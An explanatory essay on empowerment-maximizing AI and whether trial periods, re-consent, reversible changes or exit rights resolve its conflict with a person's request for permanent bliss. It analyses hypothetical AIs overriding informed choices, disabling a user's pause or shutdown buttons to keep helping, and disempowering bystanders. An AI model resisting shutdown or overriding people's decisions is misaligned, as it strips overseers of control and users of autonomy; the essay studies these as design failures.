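# Reversible bliss, trial periods and exit rights as compromises for option-preserving AI

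## Why an AI that protects options might refuse people permanent bliss

An option-preserving AI is an AI system designed to keep many future outcomes within a person's reach and let that person choose among them, rather than to make people happy. Several researchers think this is a safer goal for a powerful AI than happiness, and some have built small systems that pursue it, mostly in simulated worlds.

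The goal of preserving people's options can conflict with the wishes of a person who wants to stop choosing, and the clearest example is a request for permanent bliss. Suppose a future technology could safely give a person pleasure for the rest of her life, and a competent adult who understood it asked for it. An AI that protects her options has a reason to stop her, but respect for her decision is a reason to let her go ahead. The obvious compromises are to let her try bliss first, ask her again at intervals, make the change to her brain reversible, or promise her a way out. It is less clear whether any of these would resolve the conflict.

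Wireheading is one route to permanent bliss. It means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, the circuits that normally make an animal come back for food or company. AI researchers also use the word for a machine that tampers with its own reward signal, but here it refers only to people. The idea owes much to a 1954 report by the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small current into certain parts of their own brains. An implant or a drug might one day make a person feel wonderful regardless of how the rest of her life was going.

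In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists stimulating a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. He asked whether we would plug in for life, with a short break every two years to pick the next programme. He thought we would not, because we want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. In 1989 he narrowed his objection to spending the rest of one's life on the machine, and allowed that a temporary visit might teach a person something or give pleasures that are quite acceptable in limited doses. He added that someone on the machine would seem to make no choices, and certainly no free ones.

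Both routes lead to bliss, a deep hedonic state of intense, lasting pleasure produced directly in the brain or by a fully controlled experience.

### Why protect options at all

An assistant that protects options need not know what people want. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) starts from the observation that human goals are hard to state in full and may be ambiguous or even contradictory. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things, such as staying alive and having resources, help with nearly any final goal. The ability to reach many future states is perhaps the most general of these, so an assistant that increases this ability will probably help a person even if it doesn't know her goals.

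In one test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, two agents move about a grid. A "leader" tries to reach an apple on the far side of a door, and only the assistant can hold the door open, by standing on a switch. Nobody tells the assistant about the apple. Its reward depends on the variety of positions the leader can reach, and it learns to open the door. The researchers report that, across three kinds of environment, such assistants did about as well as assistants trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better, though they note that nothing guarantees success in the worst case. Permanent bliss is an absorbing state, one that an agent can enter but never leave, and the researchers count avoiding such states as part of being able to reach many states.

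Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further in the same direction. Their AI forms no beliefs about what a particular person wants, because people's goals change and an observer cannot reliably identify them. It uses a model of how people behave given different goals and a model of cause and effect in the world to score a situation by how well the person could attain each of a wide range of possible goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach beyond grid worlds, to assistants built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The assistant learns to fill in predictable text, such as boilerplate code, and to leave the important decisions to the writer, without trying to infer her goal.

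The other attraction of an option-preserving objective is that it resists a well-known shortcut. If an AI is rewarded for how happy people feel or say they feel, it can earn the maximum reward by drugging them into contentment. An AI rewarded for how much people can attain gains nothing by this, since a sedated person can attain very little. The objective therefore protects people from having bliss forced on them. Unfortunately, it does so by counting bliss as a loss, and the loss is just as large when someone asks for it.

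### Cannell's proposal and the exchange over it

Jacob Cannell makes the boldest case for the approach in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Empowerment is a term from information theory for the largest amount of information a person's actions can carry into later states of the world. Loosely, it measures how much difference she could make. Cannell holds that evolution built humans largely to seek empowerment, and that curiosity, social status and even fun are in great part offshoots of it. Cannell argues that because power helps us get whatever we value, a safe AI doesn't need a detailed and accurate model of human values and "simply needs to empower us."

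Cannell's central argument rests on four claims, at least one of which he thinks must be true. The first is that instrumental convergence fails in realistic worlds. The second is that empowerment is useless as a motive for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can), and the third is that such an AI will never learn models of itself and others. The fourth is that a selfish AI and an altruistic one differ only in whose empowerment they pursue, so the altruistic one should be no harder to build. One commenter pointed out that all four claims could be false, and Cannell's essay doesn't really rule this out. But the argument does shift some of the burden of proof, because many of the technical objections to an AI that empowers others apply equally to one that empowers itself, and few people doubt that somebody could build a self-empowering AI.

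In the comments on the essay, Charlie Steiner raised the objection that bears on bliss. He wrote that an AI that only wants him to be powerful does not care what he might want the power for. It would even oppose his using it, because using power often uses it up. Such an AI would do best by persuading him, or rewriting him, to want power as an end in itself. He compared the result to an ocean that too many rivers lead to, so that a person who arrives has forgotten where she started. Another commenter added that, in practice, such an AI would have people accumulate resources, never spend them, and like it that way.

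Cannell conceded part of this, agreeing that an agent that pursued only a person's empowerment would always prefer long-term power to a short-term pleasure such as a hundred-dollar meal. He denied that this defeats the proposal, arguing that the path that maximizes a person's power and the path that best serves their values converge over a long enough period. He attributed any gap between them to short planning horizons or heavy discounting of the future. For the short term he would add a learned model of human values, which is why his title includes the word "almost". He expects this model to be much easier to build than a model of everything people will ever want. He also suggested matching the AI's discount rate to the human one, but warned that too much discounting would undo the convergence he relies on.

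It is a fair answer about the meal, but a much weaker one about permanent bliss. It leaves short-term pleasure to the learned model of values and long-term power to the part of the AI that counts options, and permanent bliss involves both. It is a pleasure, but it also lasts for the rest of a person's life, so the decision falls to the part that counts options. Cannell remarks that people in a far more advanced future could have nearly any pleasure at any time for free, so the trade-off would hardly arise for them. But even if permanent bliss were free, it would take up all the time a person has left.

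JenniferRM, another commenter, asked what the AI would do if, after five hundred years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, she decided that she had had enough and wished to die. Cannell answered that an AI working solely for her empowerment would never want her to give up, though by then it might have made her so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. He thought an AI that served humanity as a whole might tolerate some such decisions, since they would barely lower humanity's total empowerment. JenniferRM still thought that if she had to overpower the AI, or bargain with it, to get something she might validly want, its designers had already failed. An AI of this sort would also disfavor any other choice that left her less than maximally powerful.

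A third commenter, who had considered a research project on human empowerment and dropped it partly for this reason, argued more generally that people sometimes want to commit themselves and live with the consequences, like a tourist who boards a deep-sea submarine or a protester who has herself tied to a tree. The commenter cited an experiment in *Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the weight on the pilot's empowerment was set too high, the copilot took over and hovered, because a landed craft has fewer places to go. Cannell attributed this to a badly chosen setting and a game too short to show the benefit of landing. He had given a similar explanation for grid experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, where an assistant with a short planning horizon blocked the leader's way into a dead-end tunnel that held a reward,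 while one that planned further ahead stepped aside. Planning further ahead may well fix these cases, but it doesn't help with permanent bliss, because a longer horizon only adds more years in which the person's options are closed.

Cannell held to his view on suicide, though, and expects any fully successful design to prevent it. He gives the example of Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray gives him a small tumour that makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and even the later Bob would probably accept a cure if he believed in it. Cannell argues that suicidal wishes come from suffering, and that nearly everyone would take an option that ended the suffering without killing them. A commenter replied that several countries permit euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral course. Either way, the argument about Bob does not carry over to bliss, because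 a woman who asks for permanent bliss need not be suffering and may have no tumour to cure. If anything, she is asking for what Cannell would offer Bob, an end to suffering without death.

Later in the thread, Cannell acknowledged that his convergence result holds only for some sets of values and clearly fails for people who want to die. It will probably also fail for the person who wants permanent bliss, because power is useful to her only until she can secure that bliss.

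### The conflict stated as an argument

The disagreement is easier to handle in numbered steps.

1. Permanent bliss closes nearly all of a person's options.
2. An option-preserving AI acts to keep people's options open, and so blocks a step that would close nearly all of them.
3. An informed adult chooses permanent bliss.
4. Respect for choice forbids anyone to block an informed adult's decision about her own life.

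The AI will therefore treat her in a way that respect for choice forbids. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting a premise or changing the world so that one is no longer true.

Premise 1 is the most secure, as long as the options are options in the shared world. Someone in an experience machine might feel that she was making decisions all day, but nothing outside the tank would depend on them.

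Premise 2 needs more care, because option-preserving AIs do not all behave alike. Heitzig and Potham show that theirs would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, in case the person had made a mistake, and would then obey, since a person whose orders never take effect cannot attain her goals. In their worked example, with a one-in-ten chance of error at each step, the AI asks for one confirmation after the order. This result may not apply to the woman who wants bliss, because the proof assumes an AI that gives no weight to her power at later times and so ignores whatever the order closes off afterwards. They conjecture, without proof, that an AI that does look ahead would give someone the means of harming herself only if it believed that she most probably would not use them for that. They do not discuss bliss, but if such an AI scored it as they score self-harm, it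 would withhold the device from people who were certain to use it.

Premise 4 also has a weakness. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how people fare by what they are really able to do and be. On their account, an AI assists someone when it helps her advance the plans that matter to her. They list unjustified paternalism, along with coercion and domination, among the ways an AI can fail to do this, which implies that some paternalism is justified. They also hold that everyone has a claim to be able to function above a basic threshold in each of several areas of life, and a person in permanent bliss would very likely fall below it. But people may usually decline to press their claims, so I do not see how the threshold alone could entitle an AI to keep someone above it against her will.

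### Four designs and one test

A trial period is a limited stay in bliss, after which the person decides whether to continue. It challenges premise 3 on the grounds that nobody can make an informed choice of a state they have never been in. If that is right, an AI that requires a trial first does not override an informed choice.

Under periodic re-consent, a stay in bliss continues only if the person agrees again at set intervals. This addresses premise 1 because each agreement closes her options for at most one interval.

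Reversible neural modification would produce bliss through a brain change that doctors or machines could later undo. It also counters premise 1, by trying to ensure that the person who could have lived another life can still be recovered.

A third objection to premise 1 is that bliss could come with a guaranteed exit, an assurance that a person who asks to leave will be let out. If she can leave whenever she asks, she keeps her other options, and the AI can protect them by making sure the exit works instead of refusing her entry.

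None of the four designs changes premise 2 or premise 4, so the AI still protects options and people keep their claim to decide for themselves. This makes the designs compromises, but it also makes them fragile, because if a design fails to remove the premise it targets, all four premises still hold.

A compromise removes the conflict between a person's choice of bliss and the AI's protection of her options only if neither has to override the other, even in hard cases. One hard case is a woman who has finished her trial and wants never to be asked again whether to continue. Another is a man whose bliss has left him unable to want the exit he was promised. Someone who tries bliss for a week and goes home satisfied is an easy case, which won't reveal whether the compromise fails, because that person was never in conflict with the AI for long.

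## How option-preserving objectives score bliss that can be left

An option-preserving AI gives permanent bliss a low score because a person in it can't go anywhere else. An exit should raise the score, and we can check this by comparing the AI's scores for a person in bliss with and without one. The result depends on what the AI counts as an option. Researchers have proposed at least three measures, which give different scores for people who have an exit but never use it.

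### Three ways to count a person's options

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who introduced empowerment in 2005, defined it as a channel capacity, like that of a telephone line, with a person's actions as the input and the later state of the world as the output. For a person in state s who takes n actions, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives the formula as

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

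Here A is the sequence of n actions and S′ is the state of the world n steps later. I is mutual information, the number of bits an observer would learn about S′ from knowing A. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions. If each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in n steps. Eight reachable states give 3 bits, and one gives 0. The maximum includes things the person could do but never would, which matters a great deal for bliss.

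Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a measure that an assistant could estimate just by watching. To compute someone else's empowerment, the assistant needs a list of her possible actions and a simulator in which to try them out. Choice, their alternative, needs only a record of where she tends to go. Discrete choice is the number of states in which she has some chance of being after n steps, given how she behaves. Entropic choice also takes the probabilities into account:

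entropic choice(s) = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′)

where p(s′) is the probability that she is in state s′ after n steps. If she is equally likely to be in any of eight states, this comes to 3 bits. If she is almost certain to be in one of them, it is close to 0. In larger worlds the researchers simplify further and use only the unpredictability of her next action.

Choice seems to go along with success in their experiments. In one game, two agents had to cooperate to pick apples. With a cooperative partner, the leader had 55% of its maximum choice and earned 94% of the maximum reward. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19% and 4%. But the leader always wanted apples, so the result is a poor guide to a person who wants to stay where she is.

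Heitzig and Potham count goals. A goal, for them, is a set of states in which the person would have got what she wanted. For each possible goal g the AI computes her goal-attainment capability, the discounted probability that she would reach g if she had that goal:

C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s; otherwise C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g)

The next state is s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts each step of delay. If the person ends up in a final state outside the goal, C is 0. The expectation rests on a model of how a person with that goal actually behaves, mistakes included, and on how the AI itself will act. Her power is then

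power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)²

with the sum running over all the goals. Squaring rewards reliability. Someone who can pick either of two certain outcomes has 1 + 1 = 2 under the logarithm, which makes 1 bit. Someone who can only pick between two coin tosses, with four possible results at one half each, has 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this form from axioms, for example that a goal nobody can reach adds nothing and that a person's power in two unconnected parts of life adds up. They admit that they chose the discounting for convenience. They also chose an exponent of 2, partly for symmetry, though the axioms require only that it exceed 1. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs scores log₂ k, and with an exponent of 2, a person who has no influence while chance picks among the k outcomes scores −log₂ k.

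An AI that maximized empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Under the newer metric, which models how people choose, a very long menu lowers a person's power because she picks the wrong item more often. For people who tend to choose better options but sometimes err, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably they choose. That is about six options at β = 2 and about two at β = 1. An AI using this metric would therefore offer fewer options to a person whose judgement bliss had dulled.

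### A junction and a door

In this example, a person at a junction, J, must move to one of eight final outcomes at the next step. If she is in the state of bliss, B, she can stay there at every step, or move to J if B has an exit.

At J her empowerment is 3 bits. In B without an exit it is 0, which is the AI's only reason to oppose permanent bliss. With an exit, her empowerment in B depends on how far ahead the AI looks. One step ahead she can be in B or at J, so she has 1 bit. Two steps ahead she can be in B, at J or in any of the eight outcomes. Those ten states give her log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and looking further ahead doesn't increase this.

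With a usable exit, bliss therefore scores higher than ordinary life. An AI that could place her in either state would now choose bliss, whether or not she had asked for it. The margin of 0.32 bits is partly an artifact of the layout. If she could also walk from J into bliss, both places would give her ten states within two steps and the scores would tie. If each outcome opened onto eight more, and so on, J would score higher, because a person in bliss needs an extra step to reach the same outcomes. The gap levels off at about 2.8 bits as the AI looks further ahead. At ten steps, bliss scores 27.2 bits and J scores 30. In all these versions, an exit restores most or all of the score lost in sealed bliss, even if she never uses it.

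A jump much like the one from 1 bit to 3.32 explains what happened in Franzmeyer and colleagues' dead-end passage, where an assistant with a short planning horizon blocked the leader's way to a reward. The researchers tested horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, giving later moments either little or much weight. When later moments had much weight, the assistant stood in the entrance if its horizon was short and moved to a far corner if it was long.

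The passage has a way back, so it resembles bliss with an exit. A leader inside it can reach very few cells in one step, so an assistant that looks only one step ahead scores the passage as a trap. Twelve steps are enough to reach any part of this small grid from any other, so over that horizon the leader loses no options by going in. The researchers describe the blocking as a failure that a large enough horizon and discount factor prevent.

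The method they used for comparison, from *Assistance via Empowerment*, did the opposite. It left the passage free when it looked one or two steps ahead and blocked it at every longer horizon they tried, up to twelve. In the test with the door and the switch, it succeeded only with horizons of two to five steps, so two steps was the only setting that worked in both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's approximation mixes the assistant's own empowerment with the leader's. Engineers therefore can't assume that an AI that plans further ahead will recognize an exit.

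### How likely she is to leave

If the exit works, empowerment in B is 3.32 bits however she behaves, but Heitzig and Potham's metric depends on her behaviour. To apply it, let each of the ten states be a possible goal and let γ be 0.99. In an appendix, they suggest treating every state as a goal, because a hand-picked list can give some kinds of goal more weight than others. The example departs slightly from their setting, because they assume a finite world without loops, in which nobody is in the same state twice, whereas a person in B can stay there. The equation for C still has exactly one solution because γ is below 1, and their own example about confirming orders also contains a loop.

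Let q be the chance, at each step, that a person in B who has a goal outside it leaves. If her goal is to be in B, she has already attained it, so C is 1. If her goal is to be at J, then at each step she either gets out or is still in B and can try again:

C = γ(q + (1 − q)C), and so C = γq / (1 − γ + γq)

Each of the eight outcomes takes one more step and has a capability of γC. Her power in B is therefore

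power(B) = log₂(1 + C² + 8γ²C²) = log₂(1 + 8.84 C²)

| Chance q per step that someone with an outside goal leaves | Capability C of reaching J | Power in B (bits) | Empowerment in B, two steps ahead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 3.05 | 3.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 3.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.32 |

By the same metric, a person at J has 3.14 bits. Bliss still scores higher than ordinary life if people with outside goals leave readily, and the two score the same when q is about 0.16. As q falls further, the score for bliss drops, slowly at first and then fast. At a q of 0.001, an exit that works perfectly is worth almost nothing to the person, and the AI has nearly as much reason to keep her out of bliss as if there were no exit.

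These figures depend heavily on the discount factor, γ. Someone with a q of 0.001 takes a thousand steps to leave on average, and with γ at 0.99 most of her goals have lost their value by then. With γ at 0.9999, her goals keep their value for much longer, and she scores 3.08 bits. The axioms don't specify how patient people are, and an AI that models them as patient will have little objection to a bliss that they take years to leave.

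The metric scores an exit that may never work lower than one that is only slow. If half of all attempts to leave fail but she can try again at the next step, she keeps 3.25 bits. If she gets only one attempt, with an even chance that the exit fails permanently, she keeps 1.66 bits.

### A wish that is gone

q is the chance that a person leaves *if* she has a goal outside. The AI does not estimate whether she has one.

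Suppose two people will both stay in bliss for the rest of their lives. One, a man, wants to see his daughter but cannot hold the thought long enough to press the button. His q and his power are both close to 0, so the AI has strong reason to object. The other, a woman, could press the button easily but no longer cares about anything outside, because bliss has satisfied or removed the wishes that would have led her to leave. If she had an outside goal, she would act on it at once, so her q is 1 and she scores 3.27 bits. Unlike empowerment, the newer metric therefore detects when a person wants to leave but cannot act, though it misses when a person no longer wants to leave.

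This way of scoring has some merit. A contented person who could leave at any time looks a lot like a free one, and an AI that treated contentment as a defect would be a nuisance to the many people who stay in one town or one marriage because they like it. But it gives the same score to a woman who weighed her other goals and gave them up as to a woman whose implant removed them.

A designer could try to close the gap in the behaviour model. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes a person as acting partly from habit and partly from imperfect deliberation, in shares that may vary with the person's state and goal. If staying in bliss counts as a habit that determines 99 steps in 100, and deliberation would always lead her to leave, her q is 0.01 and her power falls to 1.67 bits. But her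 staying can be entered in the formula as either a habit or a preference, so someone has to decide which it is, and that decision determines whether the AI objects.

Measures based on what people actually do have the opposite fault. Suppose a person in B leaves with a chance of 0.01 per step and then picks among the eight outcomes at random. Two steps ahead, her discrete choice is the full ten states, since she could be in any of them. Her entropic choice is only 0.19 bits, and at a chance of 0.001 it is 0.03. So entropic choice does fall when the wish to leave fades. But it falls just as far for a woman who stays because she has thought about it and prefers to. It is also low for anyone at J who is certain which outcome they want. The man at J who has wanted to be a doctor since he was six has an entropic choice of 0, even though seven other outcomes are open to him. An AI that acted on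 this measure would have a reason to make him less certain.

Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise that would bring a person's actual wishes back in. The AI would start out ignorant of her goals, learn about them, and weight each possible goal by its current estimate of that goal's probability. How fast it learned and unlearned would determine where it fell between an AI that only empowers people and an ordinary assistant. They do not discuss bliss, but if such an AI became certain that bliss was all she would ever want, it would give bliss without an exit the highest possible score and could remove the exit without counting any loss. If it never became certain, it would still value the exit, to a degree that depended on the weights it gave her other possible goals.

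An exit also gives the AI a preference about whether she uses it. The assistants of Franzmeyer and colleagues maximize a discounted sum of the leader's choice over time. We can compute a similar sum for empowerment in the junction example, with a discount of 0.99 per step and a horizon of two. A person who stays in bliss forever, beside an open door, has 3.32 bits at every step, for a sum of about 332. A person who leaves at once has 3.32 bits in B, 3 bits at J, and then nothing, because the outcomes are final. Her sum is about 6.3. Charlie Steiner's complaint against Cannell's proposal, that using power often uses it up, applies here. The AI would have tried to keep her out of sealed bliss, but it would much prefer that she never leave bliss that has an exit. Because this preference depends on how the world branches and not on whether bliss is good for her, it would reverse in the world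 where every outcome branches into eight more, since she would then lose options by staying.

The measures also depend on what counts as a state. The person in Nozick's experience machine chooses a new programme every two years. If the AI's world model treats sixteen programmes as sixteen different states, and she can switch among them at will, her empowerment inside the machine is 4 bits even if she can never leave, which is more than she has at the junction. Counting only states of the shared world removes the problem, but the designer must add this as an extra rule. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate world models and goal sets could lead an AI into wishful thinking.

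### Orders, pauses and dangerous means

Heitzig and Potham work through several situations relevant to how an AI acting on such scores would respond to a request for bliss, and their results do not all suggest the same response.

The rule of asking for one confirmation and then obeying comes from a short calculation. The AI commits itself in advance to doing A or B once she has asked for it k times in a row, counting the original order. At each request she slips with probability ε. If her answers disagree, she starts again. Her capability of getting what she wants is

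γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

With γ at 0.99 and slips one time in ten, this comes to 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it waits for two requests (the order and one confirmation) and 0.958 if it waits for three, so two requests are best. With slips one time in a hundred the AI should obey immediately, and with slips three times in ten it should wait for three requests. Past some point, more frequent slips make it better to require fewer requests, because a person who slips that often will also fail to confirm orders she meant.

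The formula treats each error as an independent, accidental slip, but a woman with a false idea of what bliss is like will confirm her order as firmly as she gave it. The result also needs two assumptions that favour obedience. The AI is fully impatient, giving no weight to her later power, and it commits itself before she speaks, when the chance to get either A or B still counts as part of her power. If it decided after she spoke, even a fully impatient AI would compare sealed bliss, at 0 bits, with whatever power she would have if it refused, and would refuse.

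Heitzig and Potham also model a person who has one button to pause the AI and another to destroy it. Her power, measured in bits, is greater while the AI is helping her, and each working button adds one bit because it gives her one more thing to decide. The AI weighs that bit against the help she would lose by pressing the button. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, which would end its help permanently. In one simulation, the person has 100 bits with the AI's help and 90 without it. If the chance that she would destroy the AI is not negligible, the AI allows pausing only if it expects her to press the pause button less than about one time in eleven. Otherwise, it disables that button too.

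The arithmetic doesn't depend on the loss being an AI's, which suggests that such a system would tend to permit bliss that ends and withhold bliss that doesn't. It would also offer bliss most readily to people who were unlikely to accept it, since having the option is worth a bit to them and only using it does damage.

The same pattern explains their conjecture that the AI would provide the means of self-harm only to people who most probably won't use them. Having the means gives a person a little more power now, but using them may greatly reduce her power later.

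These results disagree about the woman who asks for permanent bliss and means it. Under the confirmation result, the AI asks her once more and then complies. Under the results on destruction and self-harm, it refuses, and the surer she is, the more firmly it refuses, because her certainty makes the loss likely. The difference comes from the weight on the future and the prior commitment, both of which a designer chooses. If her bliss has an exit, the outcome depends on q. At a q of 1, she loses nothing that the AI counts, and the AI may let her in under all the results. At a q of 0.001, her case is the same as if there were no exit, even though the exit is real and open to her.

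That gives the AI a reason to raise q, and one honest way to do so is to make promises. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with a perfectly rational person and an AI that maximizes strictly, the AI never loses by openly committing to what it would do anyway. It usually gains, because people plan better when they know how it will respond. In their 2025 version, they model people as assuming the worst of any action the AI has not ruled out. A person in bliss who thought the AI might ignore her request to leave would see little point in making it. An AI of this design should therefore want to guarantee the exit without being forced to. However, its score for the exit assumes that the AI will still be working when she asks. To correct for this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it had some small chance at every step of breaking down or turning against people. This would favour exits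 that she can open without the AI's help.

### Programmers and bystanders

Two studies from 2025 extend option-preserving assistance to settings with language models and with other people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses a behavioural version of the original measure, called effective empowerment. It is the mutual information between what a programmer actually types next and the text that eventually results, rather than the maximum over everything she could type. This cannot exceed the unpredictability of what she types next, which a language model can estimate. The researchers ran existing programs through such a model and trained their assistant to write the longest continuation that was predictable enough according to the model's estimates, and then to stop.

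Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which, and 78% preferred the trained assistant. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and it interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. The sample is small and the tasks were all competition-style puzzles, but the study suggests that an assistant can be useful by leaving open decisions to the person.

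The same rule would serve a person in bliss badly. If she says yes every time someone asks whether she wants to continue, her answer is easy to predict, and an assistant trained to take over predictable steps would eventually give it for her. Predictable text in a program is mostly boilerplate that nobody minds delegating, but even predictable consent is worthless if someone else supplies it.

The other study looks at people the assistant is not trying to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her effective empowerment over time was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment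 disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal disempowered her in 49% to 96%.

The highest rate came from goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers think these assistants treated her movements as interference with the user's goal. Empowerment-maximizing assistants with the same ability had the lowest rate. Some of the harm came from inaction. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no reason to go there.

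Reversible bliss also affects bystanders, because somebody must maintain the exit and preserve a life worth returning to. An AI devoted to one person's options will take what this requires from others without counting their losses. The obvious remedy is to count everyone's options. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where she had previously lost, with no significant change in the rest. The user's rewards fell significantly. The researchers gave both people equal weight and say there is no ground truth about whom to favour.

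Heitzig and Potham do take a position on the weights, and it bears directly on bliss. They combine individual scores as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has least. Take ξ = 1 and eight people with 3 bits each. Each contributes ⅛ to the sum, which makes 1 in total. If one of them enters sealed bliss, her power drops to 0 and her contribution rises to 1, which is more than the other seven contribute together. They also prove that, for a large enough ξ, no gain to a given number of others can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. At ξ = 3 that covers up to seven others who start with 1 bit each.

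This formula is designed so that the total changes a great deal when a few people give up their options. Cannell had hoped it would barely change, so that an AI serving humanity as a whole might tolerate their choice. Instead, the AI would treat the person in bliss as its most urgent case and readily reduce other people's options to keep a way back open for her, including a home and a job that she may never want again.

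## What a trial period can teach

Unlike asking a person to confirm her order, a trial period might correct a false idea of what bliss is like, because she would spend some time in bliss before deciding.

Nobody can judge an unfamiliar state well from outside, and a person who tries bliss reversibly risks little compared with a lifetime of being wrong. Suppose her ordinary life counts as 0, permanent bliss would be worth 10 to her if it suits her and −10 if it doesn't, and she thinks the two equally likely. If she enters without a trial, the average result is 0. If she could learn for certain from a trial whether bliss suits her, she would stay if it did and go home if it didn't, for an average of 5. No trial could be worth more to her than that. A real trial would be worth less, because it produces only her reaction, and bliss may produce a favourable reaction whether or not it is good for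 her.

### Learning about bliss and changing through it

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), separates what an experience teaches a person from how it changes her. Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, cannot learn its taste from descriptions. Eating it teaches her what it is like but is unlikely to change what she cares about or how she sees herself. Having a child often does both, and Paul calls such experiences transformative. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all recommend it, but they are judging as vampires and may approve because they have changed.

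Paul thinks the usual method of rational choice, in which a person asks how good each outcome would be for her and how likely it is, fails in such cases. She can't tell how good an outcome would be until she has experienced it, and the experience may change the standard she judges by. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover the new life and the person she would become in it.

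Bliss would probably both teach people and change them, though perhaps at different speeds. In an ideal trial, a person would learn how bliss feels and come home caring about the same things as before, as she would after tasting durian for the first time. A week might achieve this if bliss alters people's concerns slowly and a short stay leaves no lasting mark on the brain. But a week would also be too short to show her the slow change, which may be what she most needs to know about. A year would show her the change only by causing it, and the person judging the trial would then not be quite the same person who had asked for it.

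Richard Pettigrew replies that ordinary decision theory can handle both problems. He argues that not knowing how much she would value bliss is ordinary uncertainty, so she can assign probabilities to the possibilities, using the testimony of people who resemble her. Paul objects that someone who chooses this way sets aside her own grasp of what her future would be like. For the problem of change, Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes scoring each possible life by a weighted average of the value that her past, present and future selves in that life would place on it.

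Suppose her present self rates permanent bliss at 2 and ordinary life at 6, and her blissful self would rate bliss at 10. If her future self gets a weight of w and her present self gets the rest, bliss scores 2(1 − w) + 10w, or 2 + 8w. Ordinary life scores 6 whatever the weight, because her future self in ordinary life would also rate it at 6. Bliss therefore scores higher if w is more than one half. She could learn from a trial whether the 10 is right, but not how much weight her blissful self deserves, however long she spent in bliss. Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of latitude in choosing that weight. If she gave each year of life equal weight, her years in bliss would always outweigh the years before them if she stayed long enough.

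### When approval is evidence

Suppose that bliss is equally likely to be good or bad for her, and that she would approve after the trial 95% of the time if it is good for her and 10% of the time if it is bad. Among 200 such people, 100 of each sort, 95 of the first group and 10 of the second would approve. Bliss is good for 95 of those 105, so her approval raises the probability that it is good for her from 50% to about 90%. If bliss instead produced approval 90% of the time even in people it is bad for, 95 and 90 would approve. Bliss would be good for 95 of those 185, so her approval would raise the probability only to about 51%.

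The table extends the calculation. Its last column gives the value of the trial on the scale above, where certainty would be worth 5.

| Approval rate when bliss is bad for her | Chance bliss is good, if she approves | Chance bliss is good, if she refuses | Worth of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 4.25 |
| 50% | 66% | 9% | 2.25 |
| 90% | 51% | 33% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

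When bliss produces approval 90% of the time regardless, a refusal is rare but more informative than a yes, since it lowers the chance that bliss is good for her from 50% to one in three. If that chance started at 40%, her approval would raise it only to 41%, and if her scale is right she should go home whatever she said. Asking her ten times wouldn't help much, because whatever produced the first yes would probably produce the other nine.

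On some views of what is good for people, we should expect even a bad state to get an approval rate of 90%. Nozick held that a connection to reality matters to a life whether or not the person desires it. If he is right, someone whose bliss has removed that desire will approve just as warmly despite having lost something, and a trial can't reveal the loss to her because she can't feel it. A hedonist, by contrast, thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. On that view lasting bliss is good for a person by definition, so a trial tests little more than whether the equipment works.

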